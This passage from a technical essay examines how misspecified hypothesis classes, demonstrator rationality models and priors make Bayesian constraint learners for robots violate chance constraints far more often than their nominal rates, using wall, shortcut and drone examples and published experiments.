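Suppose all $n$ demonstrators carried light loads and could safely drive up to the wall at $\theta^*$. The robot now carries a heavy load and needs more room to brake, so for this robot the wall is in effect at $0.9\,\theta^*$. The hypothesis class contains only walls whose position doesn't depend on the load. As before, the robot drives to its limit $x_{\max}$, slightly past the farthest stop. If the effective wall is at $c\,\theta^*$, the same steps as in the calculation of exact coverage give

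$$\Pr(x_{\max} > c\,\theta^*) = 1 - (1-\varepsilon)\,c^{\,n}.$$

At a nominal level of 1%, the actual violation rates are:

| Demonstrations | Load has no effect | Effective wall at $0.99\,\theta^*$ | Effective wall at $0.9\,\theta^*$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1% | 6% | 42% |
| 20 | 1% | 19% | 88% |
| 50 | 1% | 40% | over 99% |

Shifting the wall's position by even 1% raises the violation rate to 40% with 50 demonstrations. As the learner locates the wall more precisely, the robot drives closer to it.

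Lowering $\varepsilon$ from 1% barely makes the robot safer. As $\varepsilon$ approaches zero, the robot drives only as far as the farthest demonstrator did, where every candidate wall is still ahead of it. But with five demonstrations, that point lies beyond $0.9\,\theta^*$ 41% of the time.

In this version, the demonstrations come from exactly the distribution that the learner assumes, and the posterior converges on the correct wall for light loads. No check of the model against these data could reveal the problem, because it arises only when the robot picks up a heavy load.

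Including heavy loads in the demonstrations doesn't solve the problem either, unless the learner records the load. Suppose half the demonstrators carry heavy loads and stop at uniformly distributed points before $0.9\,\theta^*$. Any wall closer than $\theta^*$ has infinite KL divergence, because it rules out some of the lightly loaded demonstrators' stops. Beyond $\theta^*$, the divergence grows with the logarithm of the distance. Therefore $\theta^*$ still minimizes the divergence, and the heavy robot violates its constraint 65% of the time with 20 demonstrations and 93% of the time with 50.

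### Planning with every constraint that fits

Chou and colleagues built the most complete system of this kind for robots, and their experiments show what a test can and can't establish about the hypothesis class. They assume that each demonstrator's path is at least locally optimal among the allowed paths. Such a path satisfies the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which require that wherever a small change would improve the path, some constraint blocks that change. If a path bends around empty space and no known constraint explains the bend, an unknown constraint must touch the path there.

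The learner looks for all constraints that make the demonstrations satisfy these conditions. It represents the forbidden region as one or more boxes, each described by the positions of its sides. Chou and colleagues prove that the set of consistent constraints is then also a union of boxes, in the space of parameters. Their algorithm finds the largest of these boxes, removes it from the search and repeats until nothing is left, which takes a finite number of steps.

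A demonstration is equally likely under every constraint that makes it locally optimal and impossible under all others. With a uniform prior, the posterior is therefore uniform over the consistent set, and a plan's posterior violation probability is the fraction of constraints in that set, by volume, that the plan would violate. The planner searches for a path and a collection of non-overlapping boxes of constraint parameters for which the path is safe. If these boxes fill at least $1-\varepsilon$ of the set's volume, the path satisfies the chance constraint exactly. Another path with a lower objective value may also satisfy it, because a few boxes may not cover all the parameters for which that path is safe. For more complicated dynamics or constraint shapes, the planner uses random samples from the belief, and this guarantee no longer holds.

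In the main test, a simulated quadrotor carried a payload of unknown weight around an obstacle. The learner had to infer seven unknown parameters from one demonstration, six for the obstacle and one for the limit on control effort. No flight within the time allowed could satisfy every candidate set of constraints, so the planner minimized the probability of a violation instead of enforcing a fixed bound on it. Its first plan took the quadrotor above all possible obstacles but risked exceeding the control limit, and was safe for 69.1% of the candidates. Whenever the quadrotor detected a violation, it updated its belief about the constraints and switched to a contingency plan.

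The quadrotor violated constraints an average of 0.54 times per task. A planner that sampled candidates and enforced as many as it could averaged 1.30 violations, and an optimistic planner that avoided only regions forbidden by every candidate averaged 9.10. Chou and colleagues predicted how often each number of violations would occur. For example, the first contingency plan was safe for 54.9% of the remaining candidates, so exactly one violation would occur with probability 30.9% times 54.9%, or 17%. A histogram over 500,000 trials closely matched these predictions.

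This agreement is less reassuring than it looks, because the experimenters drew the true constraint in each trial uniformly from the consistent set, which is the same distribution the learner assumes. The test therefore checks the prior-average guarantee under conditions where it must hold. It confirms that the planner computes volumes correctly and that the contingency plans work as intended. It could not have detected a wrong hypothesis class, because every true constraint came from that class.

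A second test has the same limitation, because the experimenters again drew the obstacles from the belief. In this test, a quadrotor with a two-metre laser sensor crossed a maze with five partly known obstacles. The planner's average cost was 1.28, compared with 6.29 for a planner that avoided every possible obstacle and 5.51 for an optimistic one.

A smaller test shows how much the learner's belief depends on the hypothesis class. The forbidden region had a curved boundary given by a polynomial with four unknown coefficients. When Chou and colleagues calculated how a collision on the right-hand side of the map would change the belief, the uncertainty on the left-hand side also disappeared, even though the robot would have measured nothing there. This happened because the only polynomials in the class that could explain the collision left that side free. The inference is sound, and needs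 very little data, if the true boundary belongs to the class, but otherwise the learner treats an unexplored region as safe because of the formula the designer chose.

### An obstacle that no candidate could explain

One experiment did include an obstacle that the hypothesis class lacked. A simulated arm with seven joints had to move from below a shelf to above it. Two demonstrations had partly revealed the shelf, which the learner represented as a single box. The arm swung around the uncertain region and hit another box that the learner had not modelled, on the lower shelf.

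The contact sensor detected only that some point on the end of the arm had touched something. Even so, no single box was consistent with all of the demonstrations, the free space the arm had crossed and the contact, so the learner switched to a class with two boxes, which doubled the number of parameters from 6 to 12. It then computed a new belief and planned a path that reached the goal. When people gave imperfect demonstrations in virtual reality, the arm hit the same box and recovered in the same way.

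An empty consistent set is a useful warning because the learner can detect it without knowing the true constraint. However, it appears only once the data contradict every candidate, and in this case the contradiction was the collision itself. A slow arm can survive a bump, but a car on a road might not. In the wall example, the learner gets no warning before the heavy robot sets off.

The warning also depends on a likelihood that rules candidates out completely. Real demonstrations are never exactly optimal, so Chou and colleagues replace some of the KKT conditions with penalties to handle imperfect ones. The more deviation a learner tolerates, the easier it is to mistake the effects of a wrong class for demonstrator error. Even if the set is empty, the designer still has to find out whether the class or the demonstrator model is wrong.

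Precomputed plans create a further problem, because they leave the robot unprepared for the events that would prove the class wrong. Chou and colleagues can compute contingency plans in advance so that the robot reacts quickly, but this assumes that no unmodelled obstacles appear. In one of their examples, a path crosses two uncertain points. The class contains no box that covers the second point but not the first, so the planner prepares nothing for that case. The robot can replan when this happens, but in their tests, processing a single contact with 300 possible contact points took 30 minutes. A laser scan of 30,000 points took 1.4 seconds, because each of those points is known to be free or blocked.

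When the likelihood allows for noise, the data rarely rule out every hypothesis, and the posterior doesn't show a poor fit because Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu et al., 2020) examines this problem in robots that infer a person's objective. Bobu and colleagues argue that tracking uncertainty doesn't help if the robot's hypothesis space is wrong, because the robot compares its hypotheses with each other without checking whether any of them is correct. They propose that the robot estimate its situational confidence, meaning how well its best hypotheses explain the person's input, and use this to decide how to learn from that input. They demonstrated the method on a seven-joint robot arm, using both demonstrations and physical corrections.

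The warehouse shows why this can work. With 30 of 100 recordings on the left, the odds favour the open corridor by more than 1,000 to 1. But if the corridor were open, the chance of so few recordings on the left would be about 4 in 100,000. The evidence against both candidates is strong, even though the posterior puts nearly all its probability on one of them. A robot that checked the fit would have reason to stop trusting its posterior, at least when the demonstrations include the missing feature.

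### What a richer class costs

The obvious remedy is a class large enough to contain the true constraint. The recent constraint learner of Zhang and colleagues, for example, doesn't require the constraint's shape to be known in advance. A neural network takes the robot's state and control input and returns a number whose sign marks the combination as allowed or forbidden. Trained only on safe demonstrations, such a flexible network could allow everything. The method therefore also learns how the robot moves, generates nearby trajectories that would have earned more reward than the demonstrations, and treats them as evidence of what is forbidden, because an optimal demonstrator would have chosen them if they were allowed.

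This removes the assumption that obstacles are boxes, but it still assumes that the inputs are complete. If the state doesn't include the load, no network can learn that heavily loaded robots must stop earlier. Flexible classes also tend to need more information. Zhang and colleagues write that most inverse constrained reinforcement learning needs a lot of data and is prone to violating constraints during training, and that Gaussian-process methods scale poorly with the size of the data set. Their own method avoids collecting unsafe data, but it depends on the learned model of the robot's motion and on knowing what the demonstrators wanted. It also returns a single constraint, so it provides no posterior to use in a chance constraint.

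This is consistent with theory. In the 2006 result of Kleijn and van der Vaart, the posterior generally concentrates more slowly when the class is more complex. The limit $\delta\pi$ from the previous section also becomes stricter, because a larger class leaves less prior probability for each candidate.

In the wall example, suppose the designer realises that load matters and adds an unknown factor $c$, so that a heavy robot's wall is at $c\,\theta$. If all demonstrators carried light loads, their stops contain no information about $c$, and its posterior is the same as its prior. With a uniform prior between 0.5 and 1 and a wall that the learner has located almost exactly at 12 metres, a 1% limit on the probability of violation lets the heavy robot drive only about 6.06 metres, although it could safely have gone 10.8. The robot is now safe, but the distance it may drive comes almost entirely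 from the designer's guess that $c$ is at least 0.5.

Demonstrations with heavy loads would fix this, but the number of demonstrations needed grows quickly with the number of features. Ten yes-or-no features, such as heavy or light and wet or dry, produce 1,024 combinations, and five demonstrations of each would require 5,120 recordings. A learner needs fewer if it assumes that the features act independently or that similar situations have similar limits. Those assumptions can also be wrong, and they make the class smaller again.

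An unrestricted class would be useless for planning. Chou and colleagues point out that enough boxes can represent any shape. But if the learner allowed unlimited boxes, a small one could sit at any point no demonstrator had visited, and the only plans certain to be safe would retrace the demonstrations. The restriction to one box let the arm draw conclusions about places where nobody had been. The restriction was wrong, but it still helped the arm reach the goal with 8.19 radians of joint movement, compared with 18.24 for a planner that had neither demonstrations nor boxes and needed several more bumps to locate the shelf.

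Starting with a small class and enlarging it when nothing fits is a reasonable compromise if the robot can tolerate the violation that reveals the problem. But it doesn't restore the guarantee, because after the switch, the arm's belief covered every consistent pair of boxes and still gave a third box zero probability.

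## When the model of the demonstrator is wrong

The posterior can favour a false constraint even when the learner's hypothesis class contains the true one. If people don't act as the likelihood assumes, the learner draws wrong conclusions from accurate recordings of their behaviour.

In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate examine the three models that researchers use most often to infer a person's reward from behaviour. The first assumes that people act optimally. The second, Boltzmann rationality, assumes that they choose better options more often than worse ones. The third, causal entropy maximisation, extends this to settings where chance affects the outcome of an action. Constraint learners use the same models. Skalse and Abate consider all three misspecified, because the real relationship between what people want and what they do is much more complicated.

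### A likelihood for imperfect demonstrators

Bayesian inverse constraint reinforcement learning, the method of Papadimitriou and colleagues, works on a map divided into discrete states. A candidate consists of a set $C$ of forbidden states and a penalty $\lambda$ for entering one. For each candidate, the learner works out the value $Q$ of every action in every state, meaning the immediate reward plus what the demonstrator can expect to earn afterwards, less any penalties. It then assumes that the demonstrator picks action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ with a probability that grows exponentially with this value:

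$$p(D \mid C,\lambda) \;\propto\; \prod_t \frac{e^{\beta Q(s_t,a_t)}}{\sum_a e^{\beta Q(s_t,a)}}.$$

When the rationality parameter $\beta$ is 0, the demonstrator acts at random, and as $\beta$ grows, the best action becomes almost certain. Liu and colleagues omit $\beta$ from the formula, which is the same as setting it to 1. This choice still matters because multiplying all rewards and penalties by ten has the same effect as multiplying $\beta$ by ten.

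The method starts from an uninformative prior and explores the candidates by Markov chain Monte Carlo, which moves from one candidate to another and, in the long run, visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. The method recalculates the values for every candidate. Because the likelihood is a product over single steps, partial trajectories are enough. A hierarchical version infers constraints in separate parts of the map and combines them.

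A planner can check a plan against a chance constraint by computing the share of sampled candidates that forbid at least one state on the plan's path. A map of the probability that each state is forbidden isn't enough for this. If a path crosses ten states, each forbidden with probability 0.5%, its violation probability is 0.5% when the same candidates forbid all ten, and 5% when no candidate forbids more than one.

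Papadimitriou and colleagues report that their method infers constraints more accurately and produces safer policies than earlier methods, and they propose using the posterior for active learning and robust planning. These comparisons measure accuracy rather than coverage. To measure coverage, one would generate many data sets under known constraints and count how often a plan accepted at a 1% risk of violation breaks those constraints.

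### Judging demonstrations instead of explaining them

The 2024 successor by Papadimitriou and Brown replaces the assumption about how people act with one about how they judge. A person sorts demonstrations into groups, such as good, bad and very bad. The learner assumes that the person prefers demonstration $i$ to demonstration $j$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta \bar R_i}}{e^{\beta \bar R_i}+e^{\beta \bar R_j}},$$

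where $\bar R$ is the average reward per step, including penalties. This is the Bradley–Terry model, with the same rationality parameter. The learner no longer has to work out a new policy for each candidate, and demonstrators may drive badly or break the constraint, provided that the judge notices. But the task reward apart from the penalties must still be known.

The basic model represents that one group is worse than another but not by how much. Papadimitriou and Brown therefore let the person state roughly how the gaps between groups compare. In a navigation test with penalties of 10 and 100, the learner identified both forbidden regions without this information but needed it to estimate how much worse the second was.

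Two of their tests resemble the wall example. Simulated running robots faced a boundary at position 8 in one environment and 10 in the other. The learner received 100 safe runs and 100 runs that crossed the boundary. Its mean squared error was 0.073 in the first environment and 0.20 in the second, or typical errors of about 0.27 and 0.45. The method from *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* (2022) had mean squared errors of 69.74 and 103.37 because it placed the boundary near the robots' starting point. The comparison was uneven, since that method received 200 good runs, some of which violated the constraint, and no runs marked as bad.

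Squared error doesn't distinguish a boundary placed too near from one placed too far, and only the second is dangerous. The results are also averages over five runs and use only the algorithm's best single estimate, so they don't test coverage. If a method placed its limit past the true boundary 20% of the time, there would be about a one-in-three chance of seeing no such failure in five runs.

### Too much rationality, or too little

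Suppose a shortcut is worth 1 unit more than a detour if it is open and 10 units less if it is forbidden. The drivers' true $\beta$ is 0.3, so 57% of them would take an open shortcut and 4.7% would take a forbidden one. The learner assumes $\beta$ is 1, which makes these figures 73% and 0.005%.

Ten drivers pass, and two take the shortcut. If the learner began with even odds that the shortcut is forbidden, the correct $\beta$ would raise that probability to 81%. With $\beta = 1$ it falls to 0.014%, so a chance constraint of 1% allows the robot to take the shortcut. When the shortcut really is forbidden, a learner using $\beta = 1$ allows it in about 8% of data sets, compared with 0.08% for a learner using the correct value.

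The overestimate makes a slip look almost impossible under the constraint, so two slips seem to prove that the constraint doesn't exist. It also exaggerates the evidence from drivers who avoid the shortcut. Each detour multiplies the odds of the shortcut being forbidden by 3.7 instead of the correct 2.2, even though people sometimes take a longer route for no particular reason. If nobody slips, an inflated $\beta$ therefore tends to make the robot too cautious. Designers who test only with careful demonstrators would see this excess caution but miss the more dangerous error, where the robot dismisses a real constraint.

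Setting $\beta$ too low weakens all the evidence and leaves the posterior close to the prior. Whether this is safe depends on the prior. Suppose one shortcut in 1,000 is forbidden, the learner's prior reflects this, and all five drivers take the detour. The correct $\beta$ of 0.3 gives a 5.3% probability that the shortcut is forbidden, so the robot avoids it. A learner that assumes a $\beta$ of 0.1 computes 0.86% and allows the robot to take the shortcut.

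### One stop past the wall

Occasional violations do more damage when the likelihood declares them impossible, as it does in the wall example. Suppose that 5% of demonstrators stop slightly past the limit, perhaps because the wall is only a painted line, and that the others stop at uniformly distributed points before it. The probability that at least one of $n$ drivers has overshot is $1 - 0.95^n$, or 64% with 20 drivers. The robot then considers it certain that the wall is farther away than it is, because the true position has likelihood zero. Including the small chance of passing the wall when nobody has overshot, the actual violation rate is

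$$1 - (1-\varepsilon)\,0.95^{\,n}.$$

When the nominal violation rate is 1%, the actual rate is 23% with five drivers, 65% with 20 and 92% with 50. More demonstrations make the robot less safe because its limit depends on the farthest stop, and a larger group is more likely to include a careless driver. With 20 drivers, even one overshoot in 2,000 stops doubles the violation rate from 1% to 2%.

Drivers who keep their distance have the opposite effect. If nobody stops within 10% of the wall, the robot's limit falls short of the wall for any realistic number of drivers. The violation rate is then zero, but the robot's trip is shorter than it needs to be.

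A more tolerant model can allow for overshoots, but then the robot can't drive as far. If the designer knows that the overshoot rate is 5%, the robot could drive only as far as the fifth-farthest of 20 stops. That stop is past the wall only if at least five drivers overshot, which has a probability of 0.26%. With a wall at 12 metres, the fifth-farthest stop is at about 9.6 metres on average, compared with 11.4 metres for the farthest stop of careful drivers. If the true overshoot rate is 10%, the robot passes the wall 4.3% of the time.

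Other methods define the constraint so that demonstrators may sometimes break it. Liu and colleagues describe soft constraints, which limit the expected total cost of an episode. *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations* infers such constraints. They suit costs that people manage on average, such as energy use or wear. But if each collision costs 1 and the limit is 0.05 per episode, a policy can comply and still collide in one episode out of twenty.

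### Counting the same evidence more than once

A likelihood that multiplies probabilities step by step treats each choice as new information once the state is known. But a driver who decides at the entrance to avoid a corridor may then make thirty choices that all follow from that decision, and if the reason for it was wrong, the error affects all thirty.

The preference-based method multiplies evidence more obviously. With 60 demonstrations in each of three groups, it compares each demonstration with every demonstration in a worse group, so one person's sorting of 180 trajectories yields 10,800 comparisons. If that person misunderstands what makes a trajectory bad, the error enters thousands of supposedly separate comparisons.

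A learner can also go wrong by updating repeatedly on the same data. In Liu and colleagues' account of Bayesian inverse constraint reinforcement learning, each run takes the previous run's posterior as its prior. This is correct if every run brings new demonstrations, but if ten runs reuse the same ones, their likelihood enters the final posterior ten times.

Suppose that a learner estimates a limit from readings with normally distributed errors and counts each reading $k$ times. Its posterior standard deviation is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$, so the safety margin it leaves for a 1% risk is too small by the same factor. The robot exceeds the limit with probability

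$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{2.326}{\sqrt{k}}\right),$$

which is 23% for $k = 10$ and 41% for $k = 100$.

In the wall example, the same mistake makes the robot safer. Counting every stop ten times pulls the posterior closer to the farthest stop, which is always on the safe side of the wall if nobody overshoots, so the violation rate falls from 1% to 0.1%. Overconfidence is dangerous when the posterior instead narrows around an estimate that could lie on either side of the true limit.

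### What the demonstrators wanted and what they risked

The learner also needs an accurate estimate of what the demonstrators gained from their routes. If a shortcut is worth $\Delta$ more than the detour and nobody would take it when forbidden, each detour multiplies the odds of a constraint by $1 + e^{\beta\Delta}$. Only the product of $\beta$ and $\Delta$ matters, so overestimating the appeal of a shortcut has the same effect as overestimating $\beta$. A learner that doesn't account for people's preference for a quiet street will infer that the main road is closed, and the robot will lose time avoiding it but won't break any rule.

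The error becomes dangerous when people enter a forbidden area for a reason that the learner's model omits. Ambulance drivers in a bus lane accept a penalty for the sake of a patient. If the learner's reward contains only travel time, it will infer from their driving that the penalty is small or absent, and a delivery robot will use the lane too. The learner can also underestimate how tempting it was to enter, and then it treats people's staying out as weaker evidence of a constraint than it is. Methods that construct a safe set from demonstrations with several different rewards don't require the reward to be known.

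Even a demonstrator with the right goals may accept some danger. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (McPherson, Stocking and Sastry, 2021) models people whose actions sometimes have unintended results. Its constraint allows an action if the probability of leading to a dangerous state $x$ is at most $\psi(x)$, the risk tolerance. When $\psi(x) = 0$, the constraint forbids any action that could lead to $x$, and when $\psi(x) = 1$, it allows every action.

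A learner that assumes demonstrators accept no risk dangerously infers, from experts walking along the edge of a cliff where a slip could send them over, that falling off must be allowed. McPherson and colleagues' learner can instead keep the cliff in the constraint and attribute the behaviour to accepted risk. It sets the tolerance for each state to the highest risk that any demonstrator took there, unless the surroundings make some higher risk unavoidable. A lower tolerance would rule out the demonstration, and a higher one would explain the data less well.

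One reckless demonstration can therefore set the tolerance for everyone. A robot can avoid inheriting that tolerance by keeping the inferred location of the danger and applying its own stricter limit. It also has to add up the risk over a whole trip. In McPherson and colleagues' grid test, a simulated agent moved in the intended direction 90% of the time and otherwise slipped in one of the seven other directions. Each step next to one forbidden cell therefore carried a 1.4% risk of entering it, far below the test's tolerance of 25%. Ten such steps carry a combined risk of about 13%.

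The method correctly identified five constraints from 100 simulated demonstrations. The sixth it added was false and lay on the edge of the area the agent had visited, while true constraints farther out remained undetected. The experimenters fixed the tolerance at 25% for the true constraints and all the candidates, so the test shows that the learner can find dangerous states when it knows the tolerance, but not how well it can infer the tolerance. McPherson and colleagues suggest that people's judgments of risk may differ from the probabilities in the model, and leave this to future work.

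### When the robot moves differently

A constraint inferred from one vehicle may depend on how quickly that vehicle can brake. Suppose drivers on a dry road can slow down by 8 metres per second every second. From 20 metres per second, they need 25 metres to stop, so at that speed they never come within 25 metres of a wall. A learner could correctly infer that coming closer at that speed is forbidden. On a wet road, where the car slows only half as fast, it needs 50 metres. A planner that follows the learned rule may start braking at 25 metres and hit the wall at 14 metres per second. If the learner had trained on the wet road and the robot drove on the dry one, the rule would only make it brake earlier than necessary.

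*Robust Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Model Misspecification* (2024) finds that such differences between training and deployment can make inferred constraints much less reliable and lead to unsafe movements. It proposes adding an opponent to training, a second policy whose interference simulates the effects of wrong dynamics. The learner trains a policy that copes with the opponent, then adjusts the constraint until that policy matches the expert demonstrations. The method performed well in discrete and continuous environments. Its protection still depends on whether the opponent's interference resembles what the robot will encounter, and an opponent that is too strong would make the robot needlessly cautious.

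### How quickly the error grows

In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let a learner choose the environments in which an expert demonstrates a task. They measure how much true reward a policy loses by following the inferred reward in any of these environments. If the learner knows the expert's rationality parameter, the loss shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/n$ after $n$ rounds of demonstrations. If the learner assumes the wrong value, the guarantee includes an additional error that is proportional to the expert's suboptimality and does not shrink with more demonstrations.

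This penalty is fairly mild, since an expert who is slightly worse than assumed adds only a small error. By contrast, Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, find that very mild misspecification can produce very large errors in the inferred reward. They work out exactly how far behaviour can depart from the assumed model before this error exceeds a given threshold. The two results are compatible because Villin and colleagues assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and measure the performance of the resulting policy, whereas Skalse and Abate study the inferred reward itself and a wider range of behavioural models.

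Neither result bounds a violation rate, and a small loss of reward doesn't imply a small risk. A robot that stops 1% too far from its starting point performs almost as well by most measures, but in the wall example an error of that size raised the violation rate to 40% with 50 demonstrations. A guarantee that the error is proportional to suboptimality is most useful for constraints where harm also grows gradually, such as limits on total energy use.

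### Inferring rationality together with the constraint

A natural response is to infer $\beta$ too. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac et al., 2018) does this for predictions of human movement. The robot updates its belief about $\beta$ as it watches a person. If the person stops behaving as the model predicts, the robot's estimate of $\beta$ falls and its predictions spread out, so it keeps a greater distance.

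The shortcut example shows how well this can work. Suppose the learner considers two values of $\beta$, 0.3 and 1, with equal prior probability. After eight detours and two shortcuts, it assigns 99% probability to 0.3, because a forbidden shortcut with two slips explains the data much better at that value than any hypothesis does at $\beta = 1$. The probability that the shortcut is forbidden rises from 0.014% with $\beta$ fixed at 1 to 80%, almost the same as if the learner had known the correct value.

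Now suppose the shortcut is still forbidden, but nobody told the drivers. They choose rationally between the routes as if it were open, and seven out of ten take it. This is close to what the learner's model predicts for drivers with $\beta = 1$ and an open shortcut, so nothing looks odd. The learner gives the higher value of $\beta$ a probability of 58%, up from 50%, and computes a chance of about one in eight million that the shortcut is forbidden.

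If the drivers in the wall example consistently misjudge the limit and stop at uniformly distributed points up to 10% beyond it, their stops look exactly like those of careful drivers with a more distant wall. With 20 drivers, the robot passes the real limit 85% of the time. A parameter for random error can't help, because the stops are no more random than the model predicts. Detecting the mistake requires information from outside the demonstrations, such as a map or a report of a collision.

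A learner can also represent particular kinds of mistakes. *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning* infers the expert's reward together with the expert's beliefs about how the environment works. Such a learner could attribute a skid on ice to the driver's belief that the road was dry, instead of concluding that the driver didn't mind skidding. But one skid fits both explanations, so to choose between them the learner needs a prior on how accurate the expert's beliefs are. In the paper's experiments and analysis, the resulting policy was robust when this prior assumed a highly accurate expert. If drivers are wrong about the rule itself, the same assumption would make the learner more certain that the forbidden shortcut is open.

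## When the prior is too narrow

A learner can have the right hypothesis class and the right demonstrator model but a poor prior over constraints. If the prior gives the true constraint too little probability, enough demonstrations can correct the error, unless that probability is zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so a constraint with zero prior probability still has zero posterior probability after any number of demonstrations.

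### A prior that favours distant walls

With the $1/\theta$ prior, the robot in the wall example passes the wall exactly as often as the nominal level allows. Suppose that the designer expects large rooms and multiplies this prior by $\theta^4$. Compared with a wall at 10 metres, a wall at 20 metres now gets 16 times as much weight as before. With more than four demonstrators the posterior is still a proper distribution, and the posterior violation probability of driving to a point $x$ beyond the farthest stop $m$ becomes

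$$1-\left(\frac{m}{x}\right)^{n-4}.$$

The robot's limit is therefore $m(1-\varepsilon)^{-1/(n-4)}$, and the same steps as in the calculation of exact coverage give an actual violation rate of

$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^{n/(n-4)}.$$

At a nominal rate of 1%, the actual rate is 4.9% with five demonstrators, 1.25% with 20 and 1.09% with 50. The learner leaves the margin it would have left after four fewer demonstrations, which matters a great deal when there are only five. A designer who expects small rooms and divides the prior by $\theta^4$ errs on the safe side, and the actual rate with five demonstrators is 0.56%.

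Even a tiny prior probability recovers quickly. In the buildings whose wall stands at either 6 or 12 metres, four stops were enough to raise the near wall's probability from one in 1,000 to above 1%. If the prior were one in a million, it would take fourteen stops to pass 1%.

Now suppose the wall is at 12 metres, but the designer, relying on an outdated floor plan, rules out any wall closer than 12.5. The demonstrators all stop before 12 metres, which they could also do with any wall the prior allows, so the data never contradict the prior. The posterior concentrates just above 12.5 metres, and a robot that drives to its inferred limit hits the wall every time, whether it has learned from five demonstrators or 5,000. Checking the model's fit would reveal the mistake only after many demonstrators, because even if the wall were at 12.5 metres, 50 demonstrators would all stop short of 12 metres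 13% of the time.

Designers can rerun the inference with other priors to see whether the conclusion changes. Liu, Williams and Hannig consider this a weak safeguard, because an analyst can almost always find some prior that overturns the conclusion, and in practice tries only a few.

### The false confidence theorem

A prior that spreads its probability widely can also mislead. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, consider one fixed truth $\theta^*$ and a posterior with a bounded density. Pick any level of belief below 100%, written $1-\alpha$, and any frequency $q$ below 100%. They prove that there is a set $A$ of parameter values which does not contain the truth, but for which

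$$\Pr\big(p(A \mid D) \ge 1-\alpha\big) \ge q,$$

where the outer probability is over data sets generated by $\theta^*$. For example, some false statement receives at least 99% posterior probability in at least 95% of data sets.

The proof uses a height $\eta$ that the posterior density stays below in a fraction $q$ of data sets. In those data sets, a region around $\theta^*$ with volume $\alpha/\eta$ has posterior mass at most $\alpha$, so its complement, the set $A$, has mass at least $1-\alpha$. Liu, Williams and Hannig explain the result as a mismatch of priors. If the true constraint is fixed, the only correct prior puts all its probability on that constraint.

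Whether this matters for a robot depends on which constraints its plan would break. A plan to drive to $x$ would hit a wall at any position closer than $x$, so the positions that rule it out form a half-line rather than a small region around the truth. *Which statistical hypotheses are afflicted with false confidence?* (2024) reports that the problem doesn't affect linear hypotheses like this one, and shows that it does affect, roughly, complements of convex sets. "The plan misses the obstacle" is often such a complement, because only a small range of obstacle positions would block the plan.

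Suppose a drone flies straight through a large hall in which a lamp hangs at an unknown position. They collide if their centres pass within half a metre of each other. The learner has a flat prior and an estimate of the lamp's position with a normal error of 5 metres both sideways and vertically. The posterior violation probability is highest when the estimate puts the lamp exactly in the drone's path, and even then it is only

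$$1-e^{-0.5^2/(2\cdot 5^2)} \approx 0.5\%.$$

Every straight flight therefore satisfies a 1% chance constraint, whatever the data. If the lamp is in the way, the actual violation rate is 100%.

Balch and colleagues found the same pattern in satellite tracking, where the uncertainty is often more than ten times the combined size of the two objects. Worse data can make a plan look safer. If the drone's estimate puts the lamp 2.5 metres off its path, an error of 1.75 metres gives a risk of 1.5%, and the learner rejects the flight. With an error of 10 metres, the risk falls to 0.12%, and the learner accepts the flight.

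A stricter limit still fails when the uncertainty is large enough. A NASA group treats a computed collision probability above 0.044% as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculate that this limit detects 91% of head-on collisions when the uncertainty is ten times the combined size of the objects, 65% when it is twenty times, and none when it is more than about 34 times.

They blame probability itself, because any probability not assigned to "collision" must go to "no collision". *Inference on the Miss Distance in a Conjunction* (2025) instead blames the uniform prior implicit in the usual calculation, which ignores that analysts study only objects already known to pass close to each other. It adds that false alarms are often the greater concern, since collisions are rare and frequent avoidance manoeuvres shorten missions. A robot's designer can at least change the prior. The theorem also requires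 a bounded density, so it does not apply to a distribution that puts positive probability on a single point, as *Point Mass in the Confidence Distribution* (2023) notes. For the same reason, it does not apply to a distribution over a finite list of constraints, which is why the floor $\delta\pi$ could protect the true constraint.

Widening the prior does not reliably prevent overconfidence. Liu, Williams and Hannig simulated regressions with 100 observations and fixed true coefficients, and compared a narrow prior with one fifty times as wide. With three explanatory variables, both priors gave somewhat overconfident results for some quantities, and the wide prior did slightly better. With ten variables, the wide prior was more overconfident than the narrow one for regions meant to contain all the coefficients at once. In a second simulation, of factor analysis, the error rates of ordinary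 Bayesian inference mostly matched their stated levels.

### Fitting a Gaussian process to demonstrations

The restrictions in a prior over walls or boxes are easy to see, but they are harder to see when the designer doesn't know the constraint's shape and uses a prior over functions instead. In *Gaussian Process Constraint Learning for Scalable Chance-Constrained Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Wang and Berenson (2021) describe the constraint by an unknown function $g$, where a state $x$ is safe if $g(x) \le 0$. Their prior is a Gaussian process, a distribution over functions under which the values at any finite set of points are jointly normal.

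The learner gets its data from the KKT conditions, which hold for any locally optimal path. For each moment of each demonstration, it solves a linear program to check whether the path can satisfy these conditions without the unknown constraint at that moment. If it can't, the demonstrator must have been on the constraint's boundary, where $g = 0$, and the moment is called a tight point. The method misses some tight points, for example where the boundary is flat and the best path would have run along it anyway.

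At each tight point, the conditions also restrict the gradient of $g$, which is perpendicular to the boundary. Another linear program finds a gradient that makes the demonstration optimal, and two checks determine whether its direction is unique. The learner keeps only the points that pass. It then fits the Gaussian process to the zeros and gradients together, which is possible because the derivative of a Gaussian process is also a Gaussian process.

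The planner grows a tree of trajectories from the robot's starting state. Before adding a state, it takes all $K$ states on the path from the start and computes

$$\Pr\big(g(x_1)\le 0,\ \dots,\ g(x_K)\le 0 \mid D\big)$$

from their joint normal distribution. It adds the new state only if this probability is at least $1-\varepsilon$. The calculation covers the whole path and takes into account that errors at neighbouring states tend to go together.

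The guarantee depends on the paper's assumption that the true constraint is "a sample from" the Gaussian process. It is again a prior-average guarantee, but a real tree is not drawn from a Gaussian process.

### Where the stated uncertainty comes from

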